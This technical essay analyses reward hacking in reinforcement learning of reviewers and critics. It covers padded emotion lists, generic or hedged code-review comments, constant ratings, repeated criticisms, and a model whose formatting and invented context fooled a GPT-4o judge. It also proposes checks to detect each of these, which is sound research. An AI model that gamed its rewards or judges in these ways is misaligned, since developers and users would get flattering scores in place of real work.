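The most recent case is *AffectGPT-RL*, mentioned earlier for its length penalties. The model watches a video and lists the emotions a person in it shows. Its reward compares this list with the words human annotators chose. Because several words can describe the same emotion, a program first groups synonyms using five emotion wheels, which are diagrams that arrange specific emotions under broader ones. It then calculates precision, the share of predicted groups that are correct, and recall, the share of correct groups that the model predicted. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over the five wheels.

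If the annotators chose "happy" and "surprised", a model that answers "happy, joyful, happiness, surprised" gets full marks, because the first three words count as one group. Adding "sad" lowers precision to 2/3 and the reward to 0.8. Extra synonyms don't lower the reward, and each one is another chance to match the right group. After training, the model wrote long lists of emotion words.

The developers noticed this in the model's answers, since the score gave no sign of it. They tried multiplying the reward by a penalty when the list was longer than the annotators'. For three correct words and six predicted ones, the three penalties they tested multiply the reward by 0.25, 0.5 and 0.61. (The last uses the ratio of the logarithms of the two lengths. If the annotators chose only one word, this ratio is zero for any longer list, so the penalty meant to be mildest is then the harshest.)

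All three penalties stopped the overlong lists. The unpenalised model, which gamed the reward, scored highest on the main test at 68.39, while the penalised models scored between 67.60 and 68.05. This drop was small compared with the gain from reinforcement learning, since supervised training on the same data reached only 62.84. The strictest penalty worsened the reward in training, and the paper recommends the other two.

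The fix may have been incomplete. Scores on four tests of positive and negative sentiment fell slightly, from 81.30 to 79.39 on one. The paper attributes this partly to the model naming too many specific emotions where "positive" or "negative" would have been enough.

Synonyms could also raise a cosine reward. Suppose, as in the previous section, that two reviewers' wordings of the same problem have a cosine of 0.6, and that the encoder places a comment containing several wordings at their average. A comment that states the problem once then scores 0.60 against a reviewer's wording. Stating it in two ways raises the score to 0.67, and in three ways to 0.70, though the repetition tells the programmer nothing new. These scores follow from the assumptions about the encoder, and no one has measured the effect on review comments.

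Li, Chang and colleagues got generic answers when they trained with BERTScore as the reward, but this is not a clear case of gaming because the rewards had barely changed.

### Pairing comments with the wrong reference

One way to detect generic comments is to compare each one with human reviewers' comments on a different piece of work. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this check on reviews by GPT-4, which they prompted but did not train. GPT-4 reviewed 3,096 papers from *Nature* journals and 1,709 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

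GPT-4 also split every review into separate criticisms and identified the ones that made the same point. It rated how close each match was from 5 to 10, and the researchers kept matches rated 7 or higher. They then calculated the share of GPT-4's criticisms that a given human reviewer had also made.

| GPT-4's criticisms compared with | *Nature* journals | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| A human review of the same paper | 30.85% | 39.23% |
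| A human review of another paper | 0.43% | 3.91% |
| Difference | 30.42 points | 35.32 points |

Comments from two human reviewers of the same paper overlapped by 28.58 and 35.25 per cent, so GPT-4's overlap was about what one would expect from another human reviewer. Almost all of GPT-4's overlap depended on the paper.

The choice of the other paper affects the result. For *Nature* journals, the other paper came from the same journal and the same broad field, such as the physical sciences. For ICLR, it came from the same year, and every paper was about machine learning. Many of these papers could reasonably be asked for experiments on more datasets, and GPT-4 made that request about twice as often as human reviewers did. This may be why more of the overlap remained at ICLR.

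With embeddings, the mismatched pairs give the baseline suggested earlier, which a developer subtracts from the raw similarity. Suppose a policy comments on three code changes, and an encoder compares each comment with all three reference comments:

| Policy's comment on | Reference: loop | Reference: error message | Reference: missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | **0.52** | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Error message | 0.34 | **0.45** | 0.29 |
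| Missing test | 0.28 | 0.33 | **0.47** |

The matching pairs, in bold, average 0.48, and the six mismatched pairs average 0.30. The corrected score is the difference, 0.18. Suppose a second policy writes "Could this be simpler?" about every change, and this comment has cosines of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.48 with the three references. Its matching and mismatched pairs both average 0.48, so its corrected score is zero. The two policies have the same raw similarity, although only the first policy's comments depend on the code.

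Ben Sghaier and colleagues could apply this check to CoRAL's existing comments without further training. They should pair each comment with references from the same project and for a similar kind of change. If a comment and its references concern code in different programming languages, a policy could get a good corrected score just by using the right technical vocabulary.

Even carefully chosen pairs can't distinguish a comment that finds the problem from one that only discusses the right code. "Please check how this loop handles its arguments" would be closer to the reviewer's comment on the loop than to comments on other changes, even though it identifies nothing to fix. Liang and colleagues found errors of this kind when they checked GPT-4's matching by hand. About 22 per cent of its matches between two reviews of the same paper were false. False matches are easy to make because criticisms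 of the same paper share a subject, and pairing the review with another paper removes them along with the real matches.

The check also doesn't measure usefulness, because a criticism can depend on the paper and still be too vague to act on. In the same study, 308 researchers evaluated GPT-4's feedback on their own papers. Of these, 57.4 per cent found it helpful or very helpful, but one researcher called its reasons "too vague and not domain specific".

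### A baseline that never sees the code

Another check is to train a second policy with the same references and reward, but without the code under review in its input. This policy can learn only what reviewers' comments have in common. If the normal policy scores hardly better, its similarity score is no evidence that it has learned to review.

This can change the verdict in the example above. A policy without the code might well settle on "Could this be simpler?", which earns 0.48. The first policy also earns 0.48, so its specific comments bring no extra reward over this baseline, even though its corrected score of 0.18 shows that they depend on the code. Further training could easily push it towards the generic comment. The baseline therefore tests the reward as well as the policy.

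A developer can roughly check whether a trained policy uses the code without any further training, because a policy that can't see the code can't score higher on average than the length of the mean reference embedding. If that length is 0.45, a policy that scores 0.50 must be using the code, but one that scores 0.40 may or may not be. There may be no real comment whose embedding points in the mean direction, so a more realistic figure is the average score from submitting the same comment for every code change, using the reviewer comment that is closest on average to all the others.

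The baseline can also receive part of the input, such as the file name and programming language, or the surrounding code without the changed lines. A policy that asks for a test whenever a file contains a new function would score well with very little information. Comparing several such baselines shows roughly how much each part of the input contributes to the normal policy's score. The comparison doesn't show whether the policy uses the code correctly, and a badly trained baseline would make the policy look better than it is.

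### Scoring with another encoder

If a policy has learned a quirk of one encoder, its comments should score worse with a different one. For example, the collapse of the BLEURT-trained translations was obvious on every other measure. The second encoder has to be different enough from the first, because measures built on the same underlying language model tend to agree, as Yan and colleagues found with BERTScore and BLEURT. They also point out that comparing measures can't reveal a weakness that all of them share.

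In the captioning experiment, the check was too similar to the reward because both used versions of CLIP. The check used a search program, which ranked the right photograph first for 42.5 per cent of captions from the model trained on CLIP alone, compared with 29.5 per cent of captions written by people. The model's captions had nonsense endings but also contained more details than people's captions, so part of the gain was probably real. This test couldn't separate the effect of the details from that of the nonsense.

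A lower score on a second measure doesn't prove gaming either. The repaired captioning model scored much lower on CIDEr than the supervised model, 71.0 against 110.3, but people slightly preferred its captions. The model mentioned details that the human captions left out, such as a blue sign in a street scene, and CIDEr gives no credit for those.

A second encoder would be good at catching review comments that are strange strings, but it would help little against generic or hedged ones, because the argument about the mean direction applies to any encoder.

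### Planting known flaws

A developer can test whether the policy finds problems by planting a fault in code that reviewers have accepted, for example by removing a check for failed decoding, and seeing whether the policy points it out. Liang and colleagues suggest a similar test for scientific papers, with errors inserted into the text, data analysis and equations. The earlier checks don't test this ability because they all use the reviewer's comment as the standard.

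The policy should also comment on the original code, so that a complaint it would make anyway isn't counted as finding the planted flaw. If it mentions missing error handling in 40 of 100 programs that had an error check removed, but also in 30 of the same programs before the removal, the planted flaw accounts for only ten of the 40 apparent successes. A policy that lists every possible problem could still do well on the altered programs, but its comments on the originals would show that it lists these problems whether or not they are present.

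Someone has to decide whether a comment identifies the planted flaw. This is easier than judging the quality of an ordinary review because the developer knows the exact line and what is wrong with it, but using embedding similarity to decide would bring back the original problem. Planted flaws may also be simpler or more uniform than the ones programmers make. Real faults with known causes, such as the 45 costly C++ faults that Lu, Jiang and colleagues collected, avoid this limitation, but there are far fewer of them. Neither planted flaws nor real faults test the advice on structure and naming that makes up much of code review.

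### Reading outputs at several stages

People found the lists of emotion words and the misspelled turtles by looking at the models' outputs. This check works best when repeated during training, because gaming can begin after a period of real improvement. Early in the BLEURT training, COMET scores were still rising along with BLEURT scores. In another experiment, Black and colleagues trained the generator on one learned measure of image quality and tracked the results with a second measure. The pictures were still good after 20,000 reward calculations, but by 25,000 the second measure had fallen for one of the four prompts, "four wolves in the park".

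Keeping the version of the model with the highest reward is a common way to decide when to stop training, but it is risky. Yan and colleagues chose their versions this way, and for BLEURT they ended up with a model that wrote about hotels. A developer who saves versions throughout training can go back to an earlier one, as Black and colleagues did.

Simple statistics can show where to look for gaming. A rise in the average length of comments would reveal growing lists, and a drop in the entropy of the output would reveal exact repetition. Entropy would not reveal a policy that makes the same vague request in many different wordings.

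Generic review comments are harder to spot than nonsense because each one can look reasonable on its own. "Could this be simpler?" is suspicious only when it appears under many unrelated code changes, or when the code is already as simple as it can be. Readers therefore need to read the code and compare the policy's comments on different changes. They should do this before they see the human reviewer's comment, because once they know what the problem was, they can more easily mistake a vague remark for one that identified it.

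## Does matching verdicts or separate criticisms prevent gaming?

A reward can be based only on whether the model reached the reviewer's verdict, or on how many separate criticisms the two reviews share, rather than on a comparison of whole texts. Matching verdicts is easy to game, because a model can reach the right verdict without finding anything. Generic comments score much lower when the reward counts matching criticisms, but models have gamed this too, with long lists and repetition.

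### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

HelpSteer3 is a collection of paired chatbot answers, with people's records of which was better and why. Wang, Wang and colleagues used it to measure how often a model picks the right answer but gives a flawed critique. Critiques were flawed in 26.10 per cent of correct verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24 per cent for the seven-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a model trained to compare answers. This almost never happened in mathematics, because faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right number.

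"Flawed" here means that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the critique not close enough to the human annotator's. A sound critique that made a different point would therefore count as flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded its own critiques.

The figures depend heavily on the matching rule. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures the same problem as "spurious correctness", the share of correct verdicts whose explanation misses the decisive reason. It also uses HelpSteer3, but reports a rate of only 12.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro merged the annotators' remarks into one reference explanation per pair, then judged whether each model's explanation contained the main point. Gemini 3 Pro's own rate was the lowest in the study, at 5.6 per cent, but this is hard to interpret because it wrote the references and judged the matches. In a check of 53 cases, its judgements agreed well with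 human ones (an F1 score of 0.90).

A model can reach the same verdict as human reviewers without making any of their criticisms. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human reviewers preferred the second of two answers. They noted that the first left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, and that the second left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second answer. o3 counted the characters and made three of the four human points. o3-mini made none of them and instead praised the second answer's emoji and labels. It also credited that answer for mentioning the character limit, but did not check whether the advertisements kept to it.

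Training on verdicts alone can make a model's reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured rationale consistency, the share of the human reasons that a model's list also contains. After verdict-only training, it fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76 to 61.97 per cent. If the verdict is right, stock praise earns the same reward as careful checking, so the reward does nothing to preserve the checking.

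Lai and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-14B. Verdict-only training raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. In the smaller Qwen3-8B, however, spurious correctness on the same data fell slightly, from 45.8 to 44.6 per cent.

### What a constant rating earns

A numerical rating is harder to guess than a choice between two answers, but a safe middle value can still earn a high reward. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, trained a model to review machine-learning papers and rate them from 1 to 10. Part of its reward was:

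reward = exp(−(s − ŝ)²/(2σ²))

Here s is the average human rating and ŝ is the model's rating. The reward is 1 when they match exactly and falls as they move apart, at a rate set by σ.

Suppose σ is 1 and ten papers have average ratings of 3, 4, 5, 5, 5.5, 5.5, 6, 6, 7 and 8. A model that rates every paper 5.5 without reading any of them earns an average reward of 0.63, while a model that assesses each paper and is always wrong by exactly one point earns 0.61. If σ is 2, the model that assesses the papers earns slightly more, 0.88 compared with 0.83 for the constant rating.

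Zeng and colleagues saw something similar when they started reinforcement learning without fine-tuning the model first, and its ratings collapsed to around 6. Many papers in the training data had ratings between 5 and 6, so the researchers used fewer of these and more with extreme ratings. In the example with σ at 1, making the ratings 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 equally common would lower the constant rating's reward from 0.63 to 0.42. Rebalancing alone was not enough, but with fine-tuning on worked reviews it produced ratings across the whole scale.

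A model can also give accurate ratings without writing good reviews. When trained with only the rating reward and a penalty for missing parts of the format, the model wrote generic reviews. An LLM judge gave them 3.96 out of 5 for analytical depth and 3.90 for actionable insights, slightly less than the 3.99 and 3.97 it gave the model before reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues then added a second reward for reviews that another LLM judge preferred to a reference review. This raised the scores to 4.18 and 4.12. Training lasted only 15 updates, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model would eventually have learned to game the second reward.

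### Counting the criticisms that match

The reward for resembling human critiques that Wang, Wang and colleagues added is a bonus on top of the verdict reward. An LLM judge, gpt-5-mini, compares the model's critique with the human's in these steps:

1. It extracts the core criticisms from both texts, meaning those strong enough to justify the verdict on their own. If the human found a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, only that error counts.
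2. It looks for pairs that make the same point about the same answer and take the same side. Each of the model's criticisms can match only one of the human's.
3. It calculates precision and recall, here the shares of the model's and the human's criticisms that have a match.
4. It combines precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean. This equals twice the number of matches divided by the total number of criticisms in both texts.

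In the running example, this method should avoid some problems with embeddings. "Could this be simpler?" contains no criticism that matches the request to move the declaration. A competent judge would also reject the reversed request, because it asks for the opposite edit. A hedged comment would not get partial credit for lying between several possible comments. These are inferences, because Wang, Wang and colleagues trained on critiques of chatbot answers, not code review comments.

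A list of guesses can still find matches, and the choice between recall and F1 determines whether it pays. Suppose the human made two criticisms:

| Model's criticisms | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | No |
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | Yes |

A right verdict earns 1, with a bonus only if F1 is above 0.5. A wrong verdict earns 0, and output in an invalid format earns −1.

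The cut-off limits how many wrong criticisms a model can add, but it doesn't prevent padding. If the human made two points, a model that matches both can add three wrong criticisms and still get the full bonus. If the human named one fatal error, the model can name two possible errors and get the full bonus if one is right, because F1 is then 0.67. If it names three, F1 falls to 0.5 and the bonus disappears.

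### Does the matching identify good critiques?

Wang, Wang and colleagues hand-labeled 49 of the model's critiques as correct or incorrect and tested how well LLM judges could reproduce the labels. Some judges assessed each critique directly, using the conversation and both answers. Others used F1 to compare the critique's core criticisms with those in the human's critique.

| Judge | Direct assessment | Comparison with the human critique |
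|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.735 | 0.918 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.490 | 0.857 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.265 | 0.735 |

The human critique evidently helps a judge a great deal, probably because it identifies what was wrong with the answers. With it, gpt-5-mini made 18 more correct decisions out of 49.

The 0.857 accuracy of gpt-5-mini may still be less impressive than it looks. On a yes-or-no question, gpt-4o-mini's score of 0.265 is much worse than chance, most likely because it accepted nearly every critique when most were incorrect. If so, rejecting every critique would be right about 73 per cent of the time. That is the more useful baseline, and gpt-5-mini got about six more critiques right than it would have by rejecting them all.

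Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved the highest accuracy in the test, 0.939, when it measured recall on all criticisms, including minor ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues chose F1 anyway, partly because training on recall had led to gaming. The most accurate measure for grading existing critiques can still be a bad reward, because training changes the critiques being graded.

### Did the bonus improve the model?

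Seven benchmarks tested how often the trained model picked the better answer. The paper reports average scores of 0.648 with the bonus and 0.616 without it, but the seven scores it lists for the version with the bonus average only 0.634. Its other averages are consistent with the listed scores, so the gain is probably about 0.019 rather than 0.032. This gain is small, but the bonus improved the result on every benchmark. The benchmarks score verdicts, so the improvement can't come from imitating the wording of human critiques.

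Giving the bonus even when the verdict was wrong resulted in an average of 0.628. A wrong verdict almost always came with a flawed critique, so a bonus in such cases would often reflect a mistake by the judge. When the bonus didn't require a correct verdict, the reward also stagnated or fell later in training.

The critiques also used a wider vocabulary, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs on the HelpSteer3 validation set, compared with 1,633 after verdict-only training. Words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common. This suggests that the model relied less on stock praise, although its criticisms may still be wrong.

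A test with an editor gives better evidence of usefulness. Gemini 2.5 Pro revised chatbot answers, with instructions to change only what the critique called for. With critiques from the bonus-trained model, 87.2 per cent of the revised programs passed the tests in HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, compared with 82.3 per cent for the verdict-only model. In mathematics the figures were 68.4 and 67.0 per cent. The scoring did not compare critiques with human ones, so resemblance alone could not raise these scores. A strong editor may sometimes correct an error that the critique doesn't clearly identify, but it could do this with either model's critiques.

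Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, a second model predicted the reward from the two answers and the trained model's critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that this predictor became less accurate as the trained model's critiques changed, so they kept retraining it on new critiques that they could compare with human ones. A simpler scheme that gave the bonus only where a human critique existed did worse than using no bonus.

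### Long lists and repeated criticisms

Wang, Wang and colleagues describe two episodes of gaming. In the first, they measured similarity by recall, and the model wrote too many criticisms and did worse on benchmarks. Recall can't fall when a model adds a criticism, and it rises whenever the new one matches. In the table, twenty guesses that cover both human criticisms get perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.18, so switching to F1 removed most of the incentive to write too many.

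The other episode occurred during long training runs with F1 and the reward predictor. The model wrote the same criticism over and over, and its responses became extremely long. The reward for its critiques rose implausibly while the reward for its verdicts fell.

F1 gives no credit for repeating a criticism if it is calculated correctly. Suppose the human made two criticisms and the model matches one of them. If the model writes that criticism four times, F1 stays at 0.67 when the judge counts the copies as one, and falls to 0.33 when the judge counts them separately but allows only one match. Repetition raises the score only if the scoring goes wrong, for example if the judge credits a copy with matching the human's other criticism. The error could also have come from the reward predictor, which had no human critique to compare the text with. The paper doesn't distinguish between these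 two explanations.

The researchers changed the judge's prompt so that it first checks for repeated points and gives an F1 of zero if it finds any. This addresses the gaming they had seen, but a model could still word one criticism in several ways, and the judge would have to identify these as the same point.

### One match for each reason

A broad criticism could also match several specific ones. In the Tips example, "The first answer ignores the instructions" could arguably cover the missing product name, the hashtags and the excessive length. If the judge accepted all three matches, one vague sentence would score 75 per cent recall.

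Wang, Liu and colleagues prevent this with one-to-one matching. A language model first splits the human remarks into separate, specific reasons and discards vague ones. The model being tested writes its own list of reasons, and a judge scores how well each of them matches each human reason. The program then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total score, using each reason at most once. The broad sentence could match only one of the four human reasons, and it should usually match none, because the judge is told to give zero to a criticism that doesn't locate the problem.

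Wang, Liu and colleagues contrast their method with the looser similarity used by Wang, Wang and colleagues, but the two differ less than this suggests, because the prompt used by Wang, Wang and colleagues also allows each of the model's criticisms only one match. A more important difference is that Wang, Liu and colleagues prepare the list of human reasons in advance, so the judge can't split the same human critique into two points on one occasion and four on another.

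They also use a different reward. It is average precision, which depends on the order of the model's list, multiplied by 1 for a right verdict or 0 for a wrong one. For each reason that matches, the program calculates what share of the list up to that point has matched. It adds these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. With two human reasons, the results are:

| Model's list | Average precision |
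|---|---|
| Two matches, then nothing | 1.00 |
| Two matches, then 18 wrong reasons | 1.00 |
| One match, then nothing | 0.50 |
| One match, 18 wrong reasons, one match | 0.55 |
| 18 wrong reasons, then two matches | 0.08 |

Rewarding average precision encourages the model to put its best criticisms first, which would help a programmer who reads only the top of the list. But wrong reasons at the end of the list don't lower the score, and an extra guess sometimes matches, so average precision shares part of recall's weakness. The researchers limited every model to a fixed number of reasons, such as five, in evaluations but not during training. Limiting the number of reasons during training, or using F1 instead of average precision, would remove the incentive to keep guessing.

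Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons without the verdict. The model then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons, because the reward didn't connect the two. In code review, a model trained this way could list plausible faults and then approve the change anyway.

Training with both parts of the reward raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 0.25 to 0.37 and reduced one-sided praise to 0.05 per cent of reasons. The evaluation used a different judge model from the one used in training, so the gain is less likely to have come from exploiting the training judge. On creative writing, however, rationale consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25, so most of what the model learned about human reasons may be specific to the kinds of answer it trained on.

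The verdicts also became more accurate. Averaged over two benchmarks, Qwen3-14B scored 82.9 per cent, compared with 76.8 per cent after verdict-only training. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 84.6 and 80.3 per cent.

### Requiring the decisive reason

Lai and colleagues set the reward to 1 if the verdict is right and the explanation contains the decisive reason, and to 0 otherwise. They don't count criticisms. In one of their examples, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reference explanation for choosing one answer is that it shows empathy, but the model chooses the same answer for its bulleted list. The model would get full marks if only the verdict counted, but it would get 0 under this reward.

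After training on this reward, 29.2 per cent of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 still had the wrong reasons, compared with 40.0 per cent before training and 46.9 per cent after verdict-only training. Accuracy also rose, to 76.3 per cent.

The all-or-nothing rule gives no extra reward for naming several points, but it may still favour long explanations. The judge checks for the decisive reason and rejects explanations with invented faults. True but minor complaints don't seem to lower the reward, so a model that can't identify the decisive fault could list every real one it finds. This follows from the judge's instructions, and Lai and colleagues don't report their model doing it.

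Lai and colleagues' strongest argument for checking reasons comes from using the trained models as judges. Qwen3-14B and a larger model, RRM-32B, had nearly the same verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.1 and 74.7 per cent), but RRM-32B had more spurious correctness, at 59.0 per cent compared with 40.0 for Qwen3-14B. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, each with rewards from one of these judges. The reward rose in both runs, but the copy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on other benchmarks and the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

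They repeated this with more reward models, for a total of seven. The chatbots' benchmark results correlated at 0.95 with how often the reward model got both the verdict and the reason right on HelpSteer3, but only at 0.37 with how often it got the verdict right. The exact correlations are uncertain because there were only seven models and several were versions of the same one. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer that is right for the wrong reasons is easier to game when another model trains against it.

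### When the judge rewards formatting

All these ways of matching criticisms depend on an LLM judge, and a policy can learn to influence the judge instead of finding better criticisms. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case where the judge's task was much simpler than comparing reviews. Given the reference answer to a factual question, it had to decide whether a model's answer was correct.

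Su trained several models with GRPO, using GPT-4o as the judge. One of the 16 runs behaved strangely. After about 400 steps, the judge suddenly began to accept far more of Qwen3-4B's answers, including on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that was not in the training data. The acceptance rate there rose from about 5 to about 95 per cent during training. Su analysed a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, where the rates were lower:

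| Model | Judge accepted | Contained the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 31.3% | 6.7% |

Of the answers that the judge accepted after training, 85 per cent didn't contain the reference answer. (The post's summary says that only 6.7 per cent of the "correct" answers contained it, but the table gives 6.7 per cent as a share of all answers.) Searching for the reference answer is a rough check, because a correct answer can use different words. But differences in wording are unlikely to explain a gap this large, since the other models showed no comparable gap.

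The model had learned a style of presentation. Its answers were longer and had headings, bold text, bullet points and sections labeled "Key context", some of which contained invented content. In its answers to the training questions, 59 per cent had headings, compared with at most 22 per cent in any other run.

Su confirmed the effect by asking GPT-4o to add such formatting to existing answers without changing their claims. The same judge then accepted 17.3 per cent of the untrained model's SimpleQA answers, up from 5.3 per cent. GPT-4o could have added some correct facts by accident, so part of this rise may be genuine. On the training questions, reformatting lowered the trained model's acceptance rate from 50.7 to 46.7 per cent, which suggests that the trained model's own style already suited the judge better.

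Running the judge five times on the same SimpleQA answers didn't reveal the problem, because the acceptance rates stayed between 32 and 34 per cent. A judge can make the same mistakes each time, so agreement between runs is no evidence that its matches are real.

Su replaced the long grading prompt, with its many examples and special cases, with a five-line prompt to check whether the two answers mean the same thing. The gaming did not return across many later runs. The shorter prompt may have helped, but the gaming had appeared in only one of the original 16 runs, so its later absence is weaker evidence than if it had been common.

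The same test would work for a judge that matches criticisms. A developer could take review comments that miss the reviewer's point, add headings and a confident summary, and see whether the judge finds more matches.

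## What does a model learn when reviewers miss problems or disagree?

Even with a program that compared comments perfectly, the policy would learn to predict what the reviewer wrote, and reviewers overlook problems, make mistakes and have habits. Such a program would give a reward of 1 if two comments make the same point in any words and 0 if they don't, so repetition, formatting and quirks of an encoder would not raise the reward.

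### Three reviewers of the same loop

Suppose that decoding an argument in the running example's loop can fail, and the program ignores the failure. The reviewer misses this and asks the programmer to move the declaration. A policy that reports the failure has found the more serious problem, but it gets a reward of 0.

Suppose instead that the reviewer wrongly objects that the loop skips the last argument. A policy that makes the same objection gets 1, even though acting on it might break working code. A policy that reads the loop correctly has no reason to object and gets 0.

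A third reviewer complains about every one-letter variable name. The policy can get a reward of 1 by objecting to the name "i", without working out what the loop does.

The policy has no access to the reviewer's comment when it writes its own, so it gets the highest average reward by making the comment a reviewer is most likely to make. For a real fault, that likelihood depends on whether the fault exists and whether the reviewer notices it and chooses to mention it. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the program ignores failures, reviewers notice such faults 40 per cent of the time, and they mention half of those they notice. Reporting the fault then gets an average reward of 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.19. If 40 per cent of reviewers would ask to have the declaration moved, making that request gets 0.40. Training would therefore favour the minor request even though the fault almost certainly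 exists.

Reviewers who write nothing also affect the data. Li and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a code change needs a comment, and they labeled every change without a comment as correct. Code with a fault that nobody noticed was therefore labeled correct. To train the model to write comments, they used only changes that had received one, so this part of the training included no cases where the right response was to say nothing.

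### How good are the reference comments?

*Too Noisy To Learn* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) checked a random sample of 270 comments from the training data that Li and colleagues had collected. It classed 98 of them, or 36 per cent, as noisy, meaning that they were unclear or didn't ask for a specific improvement. One example of a noisy comment is "Why do we have this flag?"

They then had GPT-3.5 sort all 117,739 training comments and kept only those it considered valid. On the hand-labeled sample, 85 per cent of the comments it accepted were valid, but it also rejected almost two-thirds of the valid ones. The researchers fine-tuned CodeReviewer, a model that Li and colleagues had released with their data, on the full set, on the filtered set and on a random set of the same size. They rated how informative the comments were for 100 code changes:

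| Training comments | BLEU, valid references | BLEU, noisy references | Informativeness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 117,739 | 6.17 | 5.41 | 3.44 |
| 39,625 chosen by GPT-3.5 | 6.97 | 5.02 | 4.27 |
| 39,625 chosen at random | 6.20 | 5.43 | Not rated |

Training on filtered comments made the model's output more informative but less similar to the noisy references, so a developer who measured only that similarity would have concluded that the model had become worse. A second model, CodeT5, did not show this drop in similarity. In one case, where the human reviewer had asked for a different naming style, the model trained on all the comments generated "What is the purpose of this line?", while the model trained on the filtered comments generated a request to rename `$prev_ref` to `$previousRef`.

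The informativeness ratings favour comments that ask for a specific change, and the filter selected for the same thing. Liu and colleagues didn't check whether the requested changes were right, so a "valid" comment can still be mistaken. They also tested only fine-tuning, not a similarity reward. Such a reward would probably encourage the same vague questions, because it would use the same kind of reference comments.

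In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard by asking whether a model that sees only the changed lines could be expected to write the comment. They judged 184 of 383 comments, or 48 per cent, unsuitable. Of these, 98 didn't ask for any change, 25 were unclear, and 61 depended on something outside the excerpt, such as code elsewhere in the file or an earlier comment. If those 61 are counted as suitable, the unsuitable share falls to 32 per cent, close to what Liu and colleagues found.

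A policy could not produce the 61 comments that depend on missing information, however carefully it read. Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that training on these comments teaches a model to guess. Removing them automatically is difficult. The best of the prompts they tried with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini reached an F1 of 0.65 at picking out suitable comments, compared with 0.55 for random labels. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

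CoRAL's reference comments come from the same collection, but only from cases where the programmer later revised the lines. This may have removed some of the idle remarks. Li and colleagues assumed that the comment helped prompt the revision, but *Distilling Desired Comments for Enhanced Code Review with Large Language Models* (2024) shows examples from their data where the revision seems unrelated to the comment. In such cases CoRAL's repair reward also has the wrong target, because it rewards a generated comment for leading to an edit unrelated to the reviewer's comment.

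### How much do reviewers agree?

NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has twice tested its reviewing by sending some submissions to two separate committees. In 2021, the committees reached different decisions on 23.0 per cent of these papers, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023). Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on about 35 per cent. The real committees agreed much less on which papers to select for talks or special mention. One chose 29 and the other 25, with only three in common.

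The 2014 experiment gave a similar result. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees agreed on about half of the papers they accepted, compared with 23.5 per cent if they had chosen at random.

These figures concern verdicts, but two reviewers can reject a paper for different reasons. Liang and colleagues compared individual criticisms, which is closer to what a similarity reward measures, and found that two human reviewers of the same paper shared only about a third of their points.

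Disagreement among reviewers limits the score any policy can reach. Suppose a code change has three real problems, and each reviewer mentions one of them. Half mention the first, 30 per cent the second and 20 per cent the third. Even if comments are compared perfectly, a policy scores at most 0.50 on average, by always mentioning the first problem. A human reviewer drawn from the same group would score 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. The policy can therefore match reviewers better than they match each other without finding anything they miss. It would never mention the third problem, even if that were the most serious.

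With a cosine reward, a policy can also score higher by hedging when reviewers disagree. The earlier calculation for a policy that hadn't found the problem also applies to one that has found every problem but can't tell which one the reviewer will mention. If two reviewers' comments on the same code have an average cosine of 0.4, another reviewer's comment would get an average reward of 0.4, while a comment whose embedding points in the mean direction of the reviewers' comments would get the square root of 0.4, or about 0.63. Understanding the code better doesn't remove this incentive, because the remaining uncertainty is about the reviewer.

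### Reporting what is there or predicting what a person would say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a general version of this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. The camera's picture could be false, so the developers train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter has access to the predictor's internal calculations. People supply the training answers by studying the actions and the video.

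Training could produce two different reporters. A direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's calculations and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video would believe. Both give the same answers whenever people can judge the situation correctly, so those training cases can't show which one training has produced.

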